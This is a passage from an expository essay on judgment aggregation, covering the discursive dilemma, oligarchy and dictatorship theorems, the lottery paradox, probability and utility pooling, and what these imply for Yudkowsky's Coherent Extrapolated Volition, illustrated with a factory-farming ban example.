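In the farming table, exactly two-thirds support each of P, Q and not-C, so the group accepts none of them. Suppose instead that in a larger population 45% accept both premises, 25% accept only P, 25% accept only Q and 5% accept neither. P and Q each have 70% support, which is enough for the group to accept them. C has 45% and not-C has 55%, so the group accepts neither. It then holds that animal suffering counts and that the state may forbid profiting from it, but has no view on the ban that follows from these two claims. Having no view isn't neutral in practice, because factory farming continues in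 the meantime.

Logicians call a set of judgments deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from those already in it. The group in this example is consistent but not deductively closed. It could fix that by adding whatever its judgments imply, in this case the ban. The result would still be consistent, since the consequences of a consistent set cannot contradict it. The group could still impose a ban that most people oppose, but it would avoid the worst outcome of premise voting, a ban that everyone opposes. If each of two premises has more than two-thirds support, fewer than two-thirds of the people reject at least one of them, so more than a third must accept the conclusion. But the group would give up independence again, since it would accept C because of the votes on P and Q.

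Thresholds can also differ between propositions. Dietrich and List show that such a rule is consistent exactly when the thresholds in every minimal inconsistent set are high enough in total that no group of consistent people could meet them all. In the farming case, a simple majority could decide the ban while each premise, or its negation, required more than 75% support. If both premises passed, more than half the people would have to accept both, so the ban would pass too. Under this rule, in the original group of three, the ban fails and neither P nor Q is decided. The rule always produces a decision on the ban, apart from ties, but it supplies reasons only when they have very broad support. This looks like a sensible compromise for a single policy, but for a series of linked policies it has much the same weakness as conclusion voting, because a simple majority on each could still produce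 a contradiction.

### Silence and the return of the veto

Letting a group leave some questions open does not help much if the group must still accept the logical consequences of its judgments. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proved this in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences* (2006). Given independence and a few other conditions, the only rules left are oligarchic, which means that some fixed set of people settles any question on which they agree. Leaving questions open can still seem natural, even desirable. Gärdenfors called the requirement that a group always have complete judgments a "strong and unnatural assumption", and Yudkowsky's plan deliberately allows for open questions.

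His theorem assumed an infinitely rich agenda and left open whether the group could accept a proposition without the oligarchs' agreement. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, removed both limitations. They showed that on any path-connected and pair-negatable agenda, a rule that satisfies universal domain, independence, unanimity preservation and deductive closure must accept exactly the propositions that all the oligarchs accept, so each oligarch has a veto. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, independently found that the agendas that lead to an oligarchy when the group may abstain are the same ones that lead to a dictator when it must answer every question.

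The farming agenda with the doctrine D shows how the vetoes arise. On this agenda, as in the dictatorship proof, a coalition that can carry one proposition can carry them all.

Suppose S and T are two such coalitions, and exactly the members of S accept P, exactly the members of T accept Q, and everyone accepts D. The group accepts all three propositions, so deductive closure commits it to C as well. Only the people in both S and T accept C, so the overlap between two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. Repeating this argument leads to a smallest winning coalition, contained in all the others. Its members are the oligarchs, and nothing can pass without every one of them. Whatever they all accept does pass, because, as under the dictatorship theorem, extra supporters never make a winning coalition lose.

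The argument also shows why a high threshold short of unanimity cannot secure deductive closure. Suppose the support of any 90% of the population were enough for the group to accept a proposition. Two such coalitions might share only 80% of the population, so 80% would have to be enough, then 70%, and so on until nobody's support was needed. If everyone must have equal power, the only way to avoid this is to require unanimity. Everyone is then an oligarch, and a single dissenter can prevent the group from reaching a judgment on any question. In the farming table, the group would accept only D, and a group of billions might not accept even that.

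The original agenda of P, Q and C is simpler. It is not path-connected, so the oligarchy theorem applies to it only if the rule must also use the same standard for every proposition. Dietrich and List show that the oligarchy result still holds when individuals, as well as the group, may leave questions open, even if the rule can distinguish people who reject a proposition from those who have no opinion on it.

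They conclude that a group should relax deductive closure or, perhaps better, give up independence. Relaxing deductive closure may be acceptable for a committee that makes occasional decisions, since its members can deal with a missing inference when it matters. It suits an AI poorly, because an agent that accepts P, Q and the doctrine but may not conclude C cannot use its own judgments to work out what to do. Giving up independence avoids that problem, but the designers would then have to choose the weights, the order of decisions or the list of premises. In the farming example, each of those choices can decide whether the ban passes.

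## Do degrees of belief and strengths of preference remove the dilemma?

Degrees of belief remove the contradiction. A group that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments can combine its members' views on each proposition separately, give everyone a say and still be consistent. Strengths of preference then let it rank policies. But combining either beliefs or preferences requires weights that people's opinions don't determine, and when people differ in both beliefs and values, the combined result can go against a policy that everyone wants.

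In the farming table, two-thirds of the people accept P, two-thirds accept Q and one-third accepts C. These shares are consistent as probabilities. A person picked at random from the three has a 2/3 chance of accepting P, a 2/3 chance of accepting Q and a 1/3 chance of accepting both, which is also the share for C. The contradiction appears only when somebody rounds each share to yes or no at one-half, because P and Q round up while C rounds down.

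Dietrich and List (2018) point out in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* that the shares of support obey the laws of probability in any group whose members hold complete and consistent views. But these shares need not be anyone's degree of belief. All three people may be certain of their views, in which case the figure of 2/3 measures only how divided they are.

### The lottery paradox

Rounding causes the same trouble for a single person. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a puzzle now known as the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If that is high enough to justify believing that a ticket will lose, a person should believe this of every ticket. Her beliefs then imply that no ticket will win, but she knows that one will. Raising the threshold does not help unless it is raised to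 certainty, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem at any lower threshold.

The lottery becomes a vote if we replace each possible outcome with a voter who accepts whatever is true in that outcome. A ticket's 99.9999% chance of losing then becomes 99.9999% support for the proposition that it loses. The earlier example of ten incompatible propositions with 90% support each is a lottery with ten tickets.

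*The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Romeijn 2007) uses this comparison to prove an impossibility theorem that does not assume independence. The group's judgment on one proposition may depend on the votes on all the others in any way, however complicated, as long as the rule ignores what the propositions mean and the order in which they come up. This freedom is not enough in the farming example, because only their meaning distinguishes P, Q and not-C. Each has two supporters and is related to the other two in the same way, so a rule that accepts one of them must accept all three.

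The general proof works the same way. Suppose the group accepts some proposition that one member rejects. Swapping that member with each supporter in turn gives the patterns of support for other propositions that are formally just like the first, so the group must accept those too. No member accepts all of these propositions, so together they are contradictory. The proof needs an agenda rich enough to contain them all, and a group in which any two members, or any two of several equal-sized blocs, disagree about something. In such a group, a rule of this kind that accepts "A and B" whenever it accepts both A and B can consistently accept only what is unanimous.

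Premise voting avoids this result because it treats reasons differently from conclusions, and voting in sequence avoids it by using the order of the questions. The median rule uses neither the distinction nor the order, and it produces a three-way tie on the farming votes. Douven and Romeijn conclude that a voting rule must take some account of what the propositions are about, which means that someone has to supply that information.

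Dietrich and List apply the results about groups to individuals. They look for a rule that turns any set of probabilities into complete and consistent yes-or-no beliefs, bases each belief only on the probability of that proposition, and leaves certainties as they are. No such rule exists if the propositions include P, Q and everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". If one did, a group could apply it to the share of members who support each proposition, and the resulting voting rule would treat everyone alike and still meet every condition of the dictatorship theorem. If a person is willing to leave questions open but wants to believe whatever follows from her beliefs, she can keep the other conditions only by limiting her beliefs to what she is certain of, which corresponds to the group rule that gives everyone a veto.

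A more flexible threshold sometimes helps. Cariani (2015), in *Local Supermajorities*, studies two rules in which the threshold depends on the votes, so that the group accepts as much as it can without contradiction. If 60% of a group accept P, Q and C and the other 40% reject all three, a fixed two-thirds threshold leaves everything undecided, but under both of Cariani's rules the group adopts the position of the 60%. In the seven-person group from the previous section, five people accept P, five accept Q and four reject the ban. Under one rule, the group accepts P and Q but not the ban that follows from them. Under the other, which requires deductive closure, it accepts nothing. With the original farming votes, the group accepts nothing under either rule, because P, Q and not-C have equal support. Person 3 could break the deadlock by falsely rejecting Q, and the group would then reject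 the ban, as she wants.

### Tolerating some inconsistency

Consistency may be too strict a standard. An author can have good reasons for every claim in her book and still believe that at least one of them is false, because people make mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Briggs, Cariani and colleagues respond with a weaker standard in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, which they apply to both individuals and groups. A set of answers fails this standard if some other set of answers to the same questions would be at least as accurate whatever the facts are, and more accurate in at least one case.

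The majority judgments in the farming example pass this test. The table gives the number of correct answers out of three:

| Judgments on P, Q and C | P and Q both true | Only P true | Only Q true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, no, no | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes, no | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No, no, no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

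The majority can never be right about everything, but no other row scores at least as well in every column. The standard still rules out accepting the ban while rejecting both premises. That combination would score 1, 1, 1 and 2, and accepting only Q is never less accurate and sometimes more.

Majority voting in an odd-sized group of consistent people always meets Briggs and colleagues' standard. The majority's answers match more of the members' individual answers than any other set does, so any alternative must match some member less well. That member is consistent, so the facts could be just as she believes, and the alternative would then be less accurate than the majority's answers. Briggs and colleagues also prove a new impossibility result, which shows that more complex versions of the paradox can still arise under their standard. Majority voting among fully consistent people cannot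 produce those versions, so they must involve another voting rule or members who are not quite consistent.

In *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, List (2006) instead grades inconsistencies by how blatant they are, measured by the size of the smallest contradictory set among the accepted propositions. Believing P and not-P is more blatant than holding five beliefs that clash only when taken together. If a group accepts only propositions with more than 90% support, any contradiction among them must involve at least eleven. The farming contradiction involves three, which List regards as still rather blatant.

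Standards like these suit a body whose answers people consult one at a time. A large encyclopaedia, for example, is useful even though it almost certainly contains an error. These standards suit an agent less well, because an agent has to combine its beliefs to work out what to do. Counting correct answers also makes sense only if moral questions have correct answers.

Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that a group's beliefs should depend on the reasons the group has, such as its evidence, and not on what its members believe. This rejects the assumption behind all of these approaches and bypasses the impossibility theorems. The view is attractive for a scientific panel, but an AI that settled P by its own assessment of the moral reasons would no longer be following people's values.

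### Averaging probabilities

A group could also leave its probabilities unrounded. Under linear pooling, the group's probability for a proposition is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. If three people with equal weight give P probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, the group gives it 60%. If members have equal weight and each is certain that P is true or certain that it is false, the group's probability for P is the share of members who believe it.

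An average of consistent probabilities is always consistent. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* also cites a much stronger result that Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner published in the early 1980s.

According to that 2017 paper, linear pooling is the only method that keeps probabilities consistent, treats every proposition separately and in the same way, and preserves unanimous opinions. Much the same requirements are met only by dictatorship when judgments are yes-or-no, but for probabilities they allow any set of weights, with dictatorship as the extreme case in which one person has all the weight. The impossibility therefore comes from forcing the group to answer yes or no.

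One defect of linear pooling is that it can lose a judgment of independence that everyone shares. Suppose Ann gives P and Q probabilities of 90% each, Ben gives them 10% each, and both think that the truth of one has no bearing on the other. Ann then gives "P and Q" 81% and Ben gives it 1%. The averages are 50% for P, 50% for Q and 41% for "P and Q", but if P and Q were independent, the last figure would be 25%. On the pooled figures, learning that P is true would raise the probability of Q from 50% to 82%, although Ann and Ben agree that it should make no difference.

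As a summary of what the two think, the higher figure gets wrong something on which they agree. An outsider might still defend it, because if P turned out to be true, that would suggest that Ann is the better judge, and Ann also believes Q.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, describe a premise-based alternative, in which the group first pools the probabilities of basic propositions and then uses them to constrain the probabilities of the others. If Ann and Ben pooled their probabilities for P and Q and treated the two as independent, they would give the farming ban a 25% chance of being right, compared with 41% if they pooled their views of the ban directly. The group must still choose between pooling views on the premises and pooling views on the conclusion, but the two methods now produce different probabilities instead of a contradiction.

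The second defect of averaging is that the result depends on whether people average before or after learning from new evidence. Let R again be the proposition that a ban would reduce suffering instead of moving it abroad, and suppose Ann gives R 80% and Ben gives it 20%. Both consider the findings of a trade study four times as likely if R is true as if it is false. If they average before reading the study, they start at 50% and move to 80%. If each reads the study first, Ann moves to 94% and Ben to 50%, and their average is 72%.

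The gap arises because averaging first is equivalent to letting both people learn the findings and then giving Ann 68% of the weight. She gets more weight because she had thought the findings more likely than Ben had. This is sensible if the aim is a good forecast, but harder to accept if equal weights were supposed to give people an equal say.

Geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 100%, gives 80% in either order. But its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose Ann and Ben both give P 50%, and P could be false in two ways: animals might lack the right kind of consciousness, or only beings that can reason might count. Ann gives these 40% and 10%, and Ben gives them the reverse. Geometric pooling over the three possibilities gives P about 56%, though both people say 50%. *Expert Elicitation and Data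 Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a general finding that no formula avoids both problems, except the trivial one of copying a single person.

Researchers disagree about how much the order of learning matters. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend to groups an argument that people whose beliefs change in the wrong way will accept a series of bets certain to lose money. They conclude that a group should update its probabilities by the standard rule, which limits how it can pool its members' probabilities. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) replies that requiring the same result in either order has little appeal when people start from different opinions, and proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling can meet. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a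 way of finding the truth. That seems right, and it suggests that an AI should not average people's guesses about factual matters such as R if it has better evidence. Averaging makes more sense for people's values.

### Adding up strengths of preference

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Economists measure this with utilities, numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone is indifferent between a compromise and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the compromise's utility is 70% of the way from her worst outcome's to her best's.

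In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of such people. Suppose that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group, like its members, prefers whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers one option if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other (a Pareto condition). The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member.

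The proof starts from the Pareto condition, under which two options that give every member the same utility are equally good for the group. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. For the group, as for each member, an even gamble between two options must also have a utility exactly halfway between theirs. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that does not affect any choice, has this property for every gamble. Arrow's theorem does not rule out this result, because it covers only rules that use people's rankings and not the strength of their preferences.

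Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the ban is worth +10 to person 1 and −3 each to persons 2 and 3. With equal weights the total is +4, so the group adopts the ban. But a utility scale has no natural unit, just as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Halving all of person 1's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, even between gambles, but the total becomes −1 and the group rejects the ban. Choosing the right scale requires comparing how much the ban matters to person 1 with how much it matters to the others, and their individual choices don't reveal that.

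One common answer is to set everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0. With only two options, this reduces to a majority vote, and the ban loses by two to one. Now suppose somebody adds a third option, a ban on all meat, which persons 2 and 3 dislike far more:

| | No ban | Ban on factory farming | Ban on all meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
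| Total | 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The factory farming ban now wins, though nobody has changed her mind and the new option comes last. So whoever lists the options can change the result, much as a drafter can by rewording the premises.

The economists Amartya Sen and Peter Diamond also objected to the theorem's assumptions. Sen argued that numbers built to represent choices between gambles need not measure how well off people are, so maximizing their sum need not maximize welfare. Diamond pointed out that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. A group that maximizes a weighted sum with equal weights is indifferent between these options. Sen's objection matters more here, because the case for giving everyone the same weight depends on the numbers measuring the same thing in each person.

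### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everyone shares the same probabilities, and his result fails without this assumption. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a ban on factory farming and disagree about what it would do to the countryside. Ann expects farms to close and hopes they will, because she wants the land to return to nature. Ben expects small farms to flourish and hopes they will. The table gives the value of the ban to each of them, compared with no ban, on a scale that makes their utilities comparable.

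| | Value if farms close | Value if farms flourish | Probability that farms close | Expected value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −30 | 90% | +6 |
| Ben | −30 | +10 | 10% | +6 |
| Average | −10 | −10 | 50% | −10 |

Ann's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6, and Ben's is the same, so both want the ban. But a group that averages their probabilities and their utilities separately gives the ban a value of −10 and rejects it. Their utilities for the ban add up to −20, an average of −10, whichever way things turn out, so with equal weights the group would reject it at any probability, not just the averaged one.

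Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Ann wants the ban only if the probability that farms close is above 75%, and Ben wants it only if that probability is below 25%. If they agreed on the probability, they would never both want the ban. Pooling beliefs and values separately resembles premise voting, which can also overrule a unanimous conclusion.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the conflict is general. They considered groups that pool beliefs and values separately, deriving the group's beliefs only from members' beliefs and its values only from members' values. If such a group also keeps every unanimous belief and never chooses an act when everyone prefers another, its beliefs must always be those of one person. Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem can arise even without separate pooling. When people's beliefs and values are diverse enough,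 a group that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference must copy a single member. If the group must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, even copying one member does not meet all the requirements.

The group could instead add up each person's expected values, which gives the ban +12. This respects what Ann and Ben want now, but the group would adopt the ban knowing that it would regret it as soon as it found out which forecast was correct. The better response is to weaken the Pareto condition, so that the group must follow unanimous preferences between acts only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proved in 2004 that a group under this weaker condition should use a weighted average of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. That restores Harsanyi's result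 in a weaker form, though it has the defects of linear pooling and the group still has to find the weights.

Better information might bring Ann's and Ben's forecasts together, but it would not settle whether P, "animal suffering counts morally", is a belief or a value. If P is a belief, the group should pool its members' probabilities for P, and an agreement that rests on conflicting views of P may be spurious. If P expresses a value, it belongs in people's utilities, and the group should respect their agreement on a policy even though they differ about P.

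### What an agent needs in order to choose

An agent needs only a consistent ranking of acts to choose between them, and probabilities and utilities provide one without yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose an AI used the shares in the farming table as its own probabilities, so that it gave C a probability of 1/3. It should then support the ban if wrongly allowing factory farming would be more than twice as bad as wrongly banning it, and otherwise oppose it. Either choice is compatible with giving P and Q probabilities of 2/3 each. The AI would not have to decide whether P is true, and it would not be reasoning from contradictory beliefs.

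Even a consistent ranking may be incomplete. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) includes a survey of methods based on imprecise probabilities, which let a group hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If Ann and Ben kept the whole range from 20% to 80% for R, the ban might be better at one end and worse at the other, and the group would need another rule to choose.

Some tasks do require a yes or no. A court has to record whether there was a contract. An AI instructed never to fund practices that wrong animals has to decide which practices those are, and people who want to hold it to its reasons may need more definite answers than a list of probabilities. It can still reason with probabilities privately and round them to yes or no only when it has to answer. But if it rounds P, Q and C one at a time, its public answers will contradict each other just as the majority's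 do. It therefore has to choose a consistent set of answers as a whole, using one of the procedures that violate independence.

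## Would idealizing people's values remove the conflict?

Idealizing people's values removes the conflict if people disagree only because some of them have the facts wrong. If well-informed people would still split over two of the premises, the conflict can remain, and better information can even create a conflict where there was none. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would act only where people's idealized wishes largely agree. This guards against contradictions but leaves the AI without guidance on the questions that divide people most.

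### How the plan combines people's wishes

Coherent Extrapolated Volition starts with a prediction of what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with everyone else. Yudkowsky describes three ways such a prediction can be a poor guide. Spread is uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today, and it ranges from results she would readily agree with once somebody explained them to results she would find incomprehensible.

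The AI then looks for coherence, by which Yudkowsky means agreement between people and not just consistency. A wish is coherent when many extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly oppose it. He wanted opposition to destroy coherence more easily than support creates it. The idealized people would be wiser than anyone alive but hard to understand, and the AI might predict them wrongly. It should therefore need less evidence to trust a prediction that people will regret a step than a prediction that they would want a specific step whose point nobody can yet see. A wish also needs more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future.

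In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reads the rule as requiring fairly broad agreement, though a smaller group with strong, clear wishes could sometimes outweigh a majority with weak, muddled ones. Yudkowsky later judged the plan too complicated for a first attempt and suggested it as a goal for the second advanced AI that a project builds. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed leaving out the extrapolation and looking for a compact, consistent set of goals and beliefs close to people's current ones. His proposal resembles the median rule, which cannot decide the farming example because three positions are equally close to the group.

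### What knowing the facts would change

Suppose P is a factual claim that research could settle. If everyone learns that P is true and still accepts the doctrine, each person's view of the ban must match her view of Q. Person 3, who accepted Q but not P, now supports the ban, and it passes by two to one. If everyone learns that P is false, all three oppose it. The majority's judgments are consistent either way.

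Idealization removes the conflict here because it leaves only one premise to dispute. Once everyone knows that P is true, the only possible conflict is between Q and not-C, and majorities of consistent people never accept two propositions that contradict each other. But idealization guarantees this only if it settles all but one of the premises. If a conclusion requires ten premises and everyone comes to know that eight of them are true, disagreement about the other two can still produce a conflict.

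New facts can also create a conflict. Suppose the ban again depends on R, the proposition that it would reduce suffering instead of moving it abroad, and all three people believe R is false. They all oppose the ban, and the majority views are consistent because they accept P and Q but reject R and C. Then a trade study convinces everyone that R is true. Person 1 now supports the ban, but persons 2 and 3 still oppose it because each rejects another premise. A majority now accepts each of the three premises, but a majority still rejects the conclusion, so the group's views have become inconsistent.

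Even when only one premise remains in dispute, a disagreement about the doctrine can take the place of the other. Here everyone knows that P is true, but person 3 thinks that the effect on food prices rules out a ban:

| | Q | Doctrine (D) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Person 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Given P, the majority's first two answers imply the ban that it rejects.

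In the running example, P and Q are both value judgments. Two people could know everything about the nervous systems of pigs and the economics of farming and still disagree about whether the pigs' suffering counts or what the state may forbid. If the informed population split evenly among the three positions in the farming table, the same conflict would arise.

Idealization could prevent inconsistent majorities without producing full agreement. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, describe several patterns of disagreement that keep majorities consistent, some of which do not depend on ordering people or propositions. In the farming case, it would be enough for one of the three positions to disappear. For example, if nobody accepted Q alone, everyone who accepted Q would also accept the ban, so a majority for Q would be a majority for the ban. Learning that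 P is true has this effect. A moral argument that persuaded one camp could have it too, even if the other camps continued to disagree.

### Changing minds together

Yudkowsky's idealized people would also have grown up together, so each person's final views would depend partly on what others thought. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, models such a process as a rule that takes everyone's judgments before a discussion and returns everyone's judgments after it. He considers five conditions:

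- The process works for any consistent and complete views that people start with.
- Everyone ends with consistent and complete views.
- If everyone already agrees on every proposition, nothing changes.
- Each person's starting views make a difference to her final views in at least one case.
- Each final judgment on a proposition depends only on people's starting judgments on that proposition.

On agendas like those that lead to dictatorship, the only process that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. The proof uses the dictatorship theorem. Each person's final views are a function of everyone's starting views, so this function is an aggregation rule, and under the other conditions its output must always match the starting views of one fixed person. That fixed person must be the same person whose final views the function gives, because otherwise her own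 starting views would never affect her final views, which the fourth condition rules out.

List concludes that for a discussion to change minds, it must deal with linked propositions together. Person 3 did this when she learned that P was true and used her view of Q to form a new view of the ban. But when people reason this way, the order in which they consider questions can affect what they conclude. List warns that an agenda-setter could exploit this in a real discussion. The designers of an extrapolation would have the same opportunity, because somebody has to decide which arguments the simulated people consider first.

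Some evidence suggests that discussion brings people's views into a more orderly pattern. List describes a study of deliberative polls, in which groups of 150 to 350 randomly chosen people ranked policies before and after discussing them. The rankings were closer to being single-peaked afterwards. Rankings are single-peaked when the policies can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. But List finds very little evidence that discussion leads to consensus.

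He suggests the effect occurs because a group finds the line that fits the most people, and everyone else then moves to the nearest ranking that fits it. In the earlier example, three people ranked a tax on meat, a ban on cages and a ban on all factory farming, and their majority preferences formed a cycle. With three options, a ranking fits a line if it doesn't put the line's middle option last. Each person puts a different option last, so each possible line fits two of the three people.

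| Option in the middle | Person who must change | Her new ranking, best first | Winner by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage ban | Person 2 | Full ban, cage ban, tax | Cage ban |
| Tax | Person 3 | Cage ban, tax, full ban | Tax |
| Full ban | Person 1 | Tax, full ban, cage ban | Full ban |

The cycle disappears whichever line the group adopts, but the option in the middle of it always wins. People could come to see meat policy as a question of how strict the law should be, which puts the cage ban in the middle, or they could come to see it differently and choose another option. In a real population, one line would probably fit more people than the others, so the choice would be less arbitrary. But an idealization that gave people a common way of looking at a question could still decide it without settling any disagreement about values.

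### Would informed people agree?

The philosopher Michael Smith once argued for a much stronger kind of agreement, claiming in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the desires of all fully rational people would converge. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement, that it has helped end disputes that once seemed as deadlocked as today's, and that some of the remaining disagreement is clearly due to bad reasoning.

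Sobel replies that history is weak evidence for what reason alone would achieve. Many past agreements rested on factual or logical mistakes, on the authority of religion, or on the exclusion of people who were in no position to object. Others arose within communities that already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, so argument may only have helped people notice how much they agreed. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which sound arguments led very different cultures to agree, but Smith did not supply one.

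Smith has since given up the argument. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable in the required sense "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each try to make their moral beliefs fit together. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Each has studied the other's starting points and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. A third party could not tell which of them reasoned badly without already knowing which moral view was correct.

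Smith now defends a more limited convergence, in which every ideal agent wants all agents to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere when others use that ability. He counts kangaroos and magpies as agents, so this could give some support to P. His account also does not protect desires that people can satisfy only by interfering with the desires of others, which might count against factory farmers. But ideal agents must still balance helping against not interfering, and he does not specify how strong each desire should be. He compares his account with only one rival and defers the argument that it is the best one. His argument therefore falls well short of showing that ideal agents would agree about factory farming.

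Yudkowsky's plan requires much less agreement than Smith's theory. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith's condition for an act to be right amounts to unanimity among fully rational people, so a single rational criminal who does not share everyone else's desires could defeat it. Smith also needed agreement among all possible rational agents, because agreement that merely happened to hold among existing people would have been arbitrary. An AI that aims to follow humanity's wishes needs only wide agreement among actual humans, whether that agreement comes from pure reason or a common biology. Smith's failure therefore removes one reason for optimism but does not prove that informed humans would disagree.

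Not every difference between people has to disappear either. If one person prefers beer and another wine, each can agree that the other should drink what she likes. Sobel borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes like these and ideals, which people want to live by even if their preferences were different. Someone who opposes cruelty as an ideal does not want to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. An AI can satisfy different tastes separately, but people disagree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals. A person who sees eating meat as a matter of taste and a person who sees it as a matter of principle could agree on every fact and still want different laws.

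Better understanding can also break up an existing agreement. List notes that two people may both give up a shared belief when they discover that they hold it for incompatible reasons. So the AI could not assume that people would still agree on what most of them accept today if they understood more.

### One person, several extrapolations

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that full information would give each person a single set of idealized views, as assumed so far. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work that some choices are between lives that would each make someone a different person, such as a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Most people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they already have the right personality for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality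 from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments do not affect the more modest standard that a person know everything she is capable of knowing.

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's comparison, if a person hates chocolate, an imaginary version of her being obsessed with it doesn't give her a reason to order chocolate pie. Yudkowsky's measure of distance records how far a person is from her idealized version, but somebody would still have to decide how much distance to allow.

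Another philosopher, David Enoch, asks why anyone should idealize people's desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports his comparison with a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show a time that does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery would not make the reading more correct. Enoch argues that, in the same way, improving people's desires makes sense if they are a guide to an independent truth about value, but not if the desires themselves make things valuable.

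Sobel thinks idealization serves a simpler purpose, which is to let a person react to her options as they really are. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them when she is equally hungry, even though only her own liking makes one the best. He defends this view for questions about a person's own well-being. On this view, Yudkowsky has good reason to tell people what happens in slaughterhouses and what a ban would do to food prices. He has less reason to make people more like those they wish they were, or to have them grow up together, because these steps change the person and not just her understanding of the options. Yet these steps are the most likely to bring people closer on evaluative premises such as P and Q.

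The discursive dilemma can arise within a single person if her values have several defensible extrapolations. Suppose she is equally likely to reach each of the three positions in the farming table, depending on which arguments she hears first. She would accept P, accept Q, and reject the ban with probability two-thirds each. An AI that recorded her most likely answer to each question would record a contradiction, although each of the three positions is consistent. If everyone were like her, even a rule that required unanimity would accept P and Q and reject the ban, because the usual guarantees of consistency hold only if each person's recorded answers are consistent.

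Yudkowsky's rule has some protection against this, because answers with so much spread should count for little. The AI could also keep each possible extrapolation whole and give it a share of the person's weight. Each extrapolation would then be consistent, so the thresholds that work for consistent people would work again. But many people's weight might then be split between both sides of the most important questions, making wide agreement harder to reach.

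### Coherence as a high threshold

Treating Yudkowsky's rule as a threshold of support is an interpretation, since he sets no percentage and weighs the strength of people's wishes as well as their number, but it is useful because it shows roughly what the rule can guarantee. Suppose the AI adopts a judgment only if more than 90% of extrapolated people share it. By the result in the section on other procedures, its judgments then cannot contain a contradiction among ten or fewer propositions. The farming conflict involves three, so it cannot arise.

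The protection weakens as the agenda grows. To rule out contradictions among a hundred propositions, the AI would have to let 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, block any judgment. If it required less agreement, it would risk contradictions that are harder to notice but just as troublesome for an agent that reasons from its beliefs.

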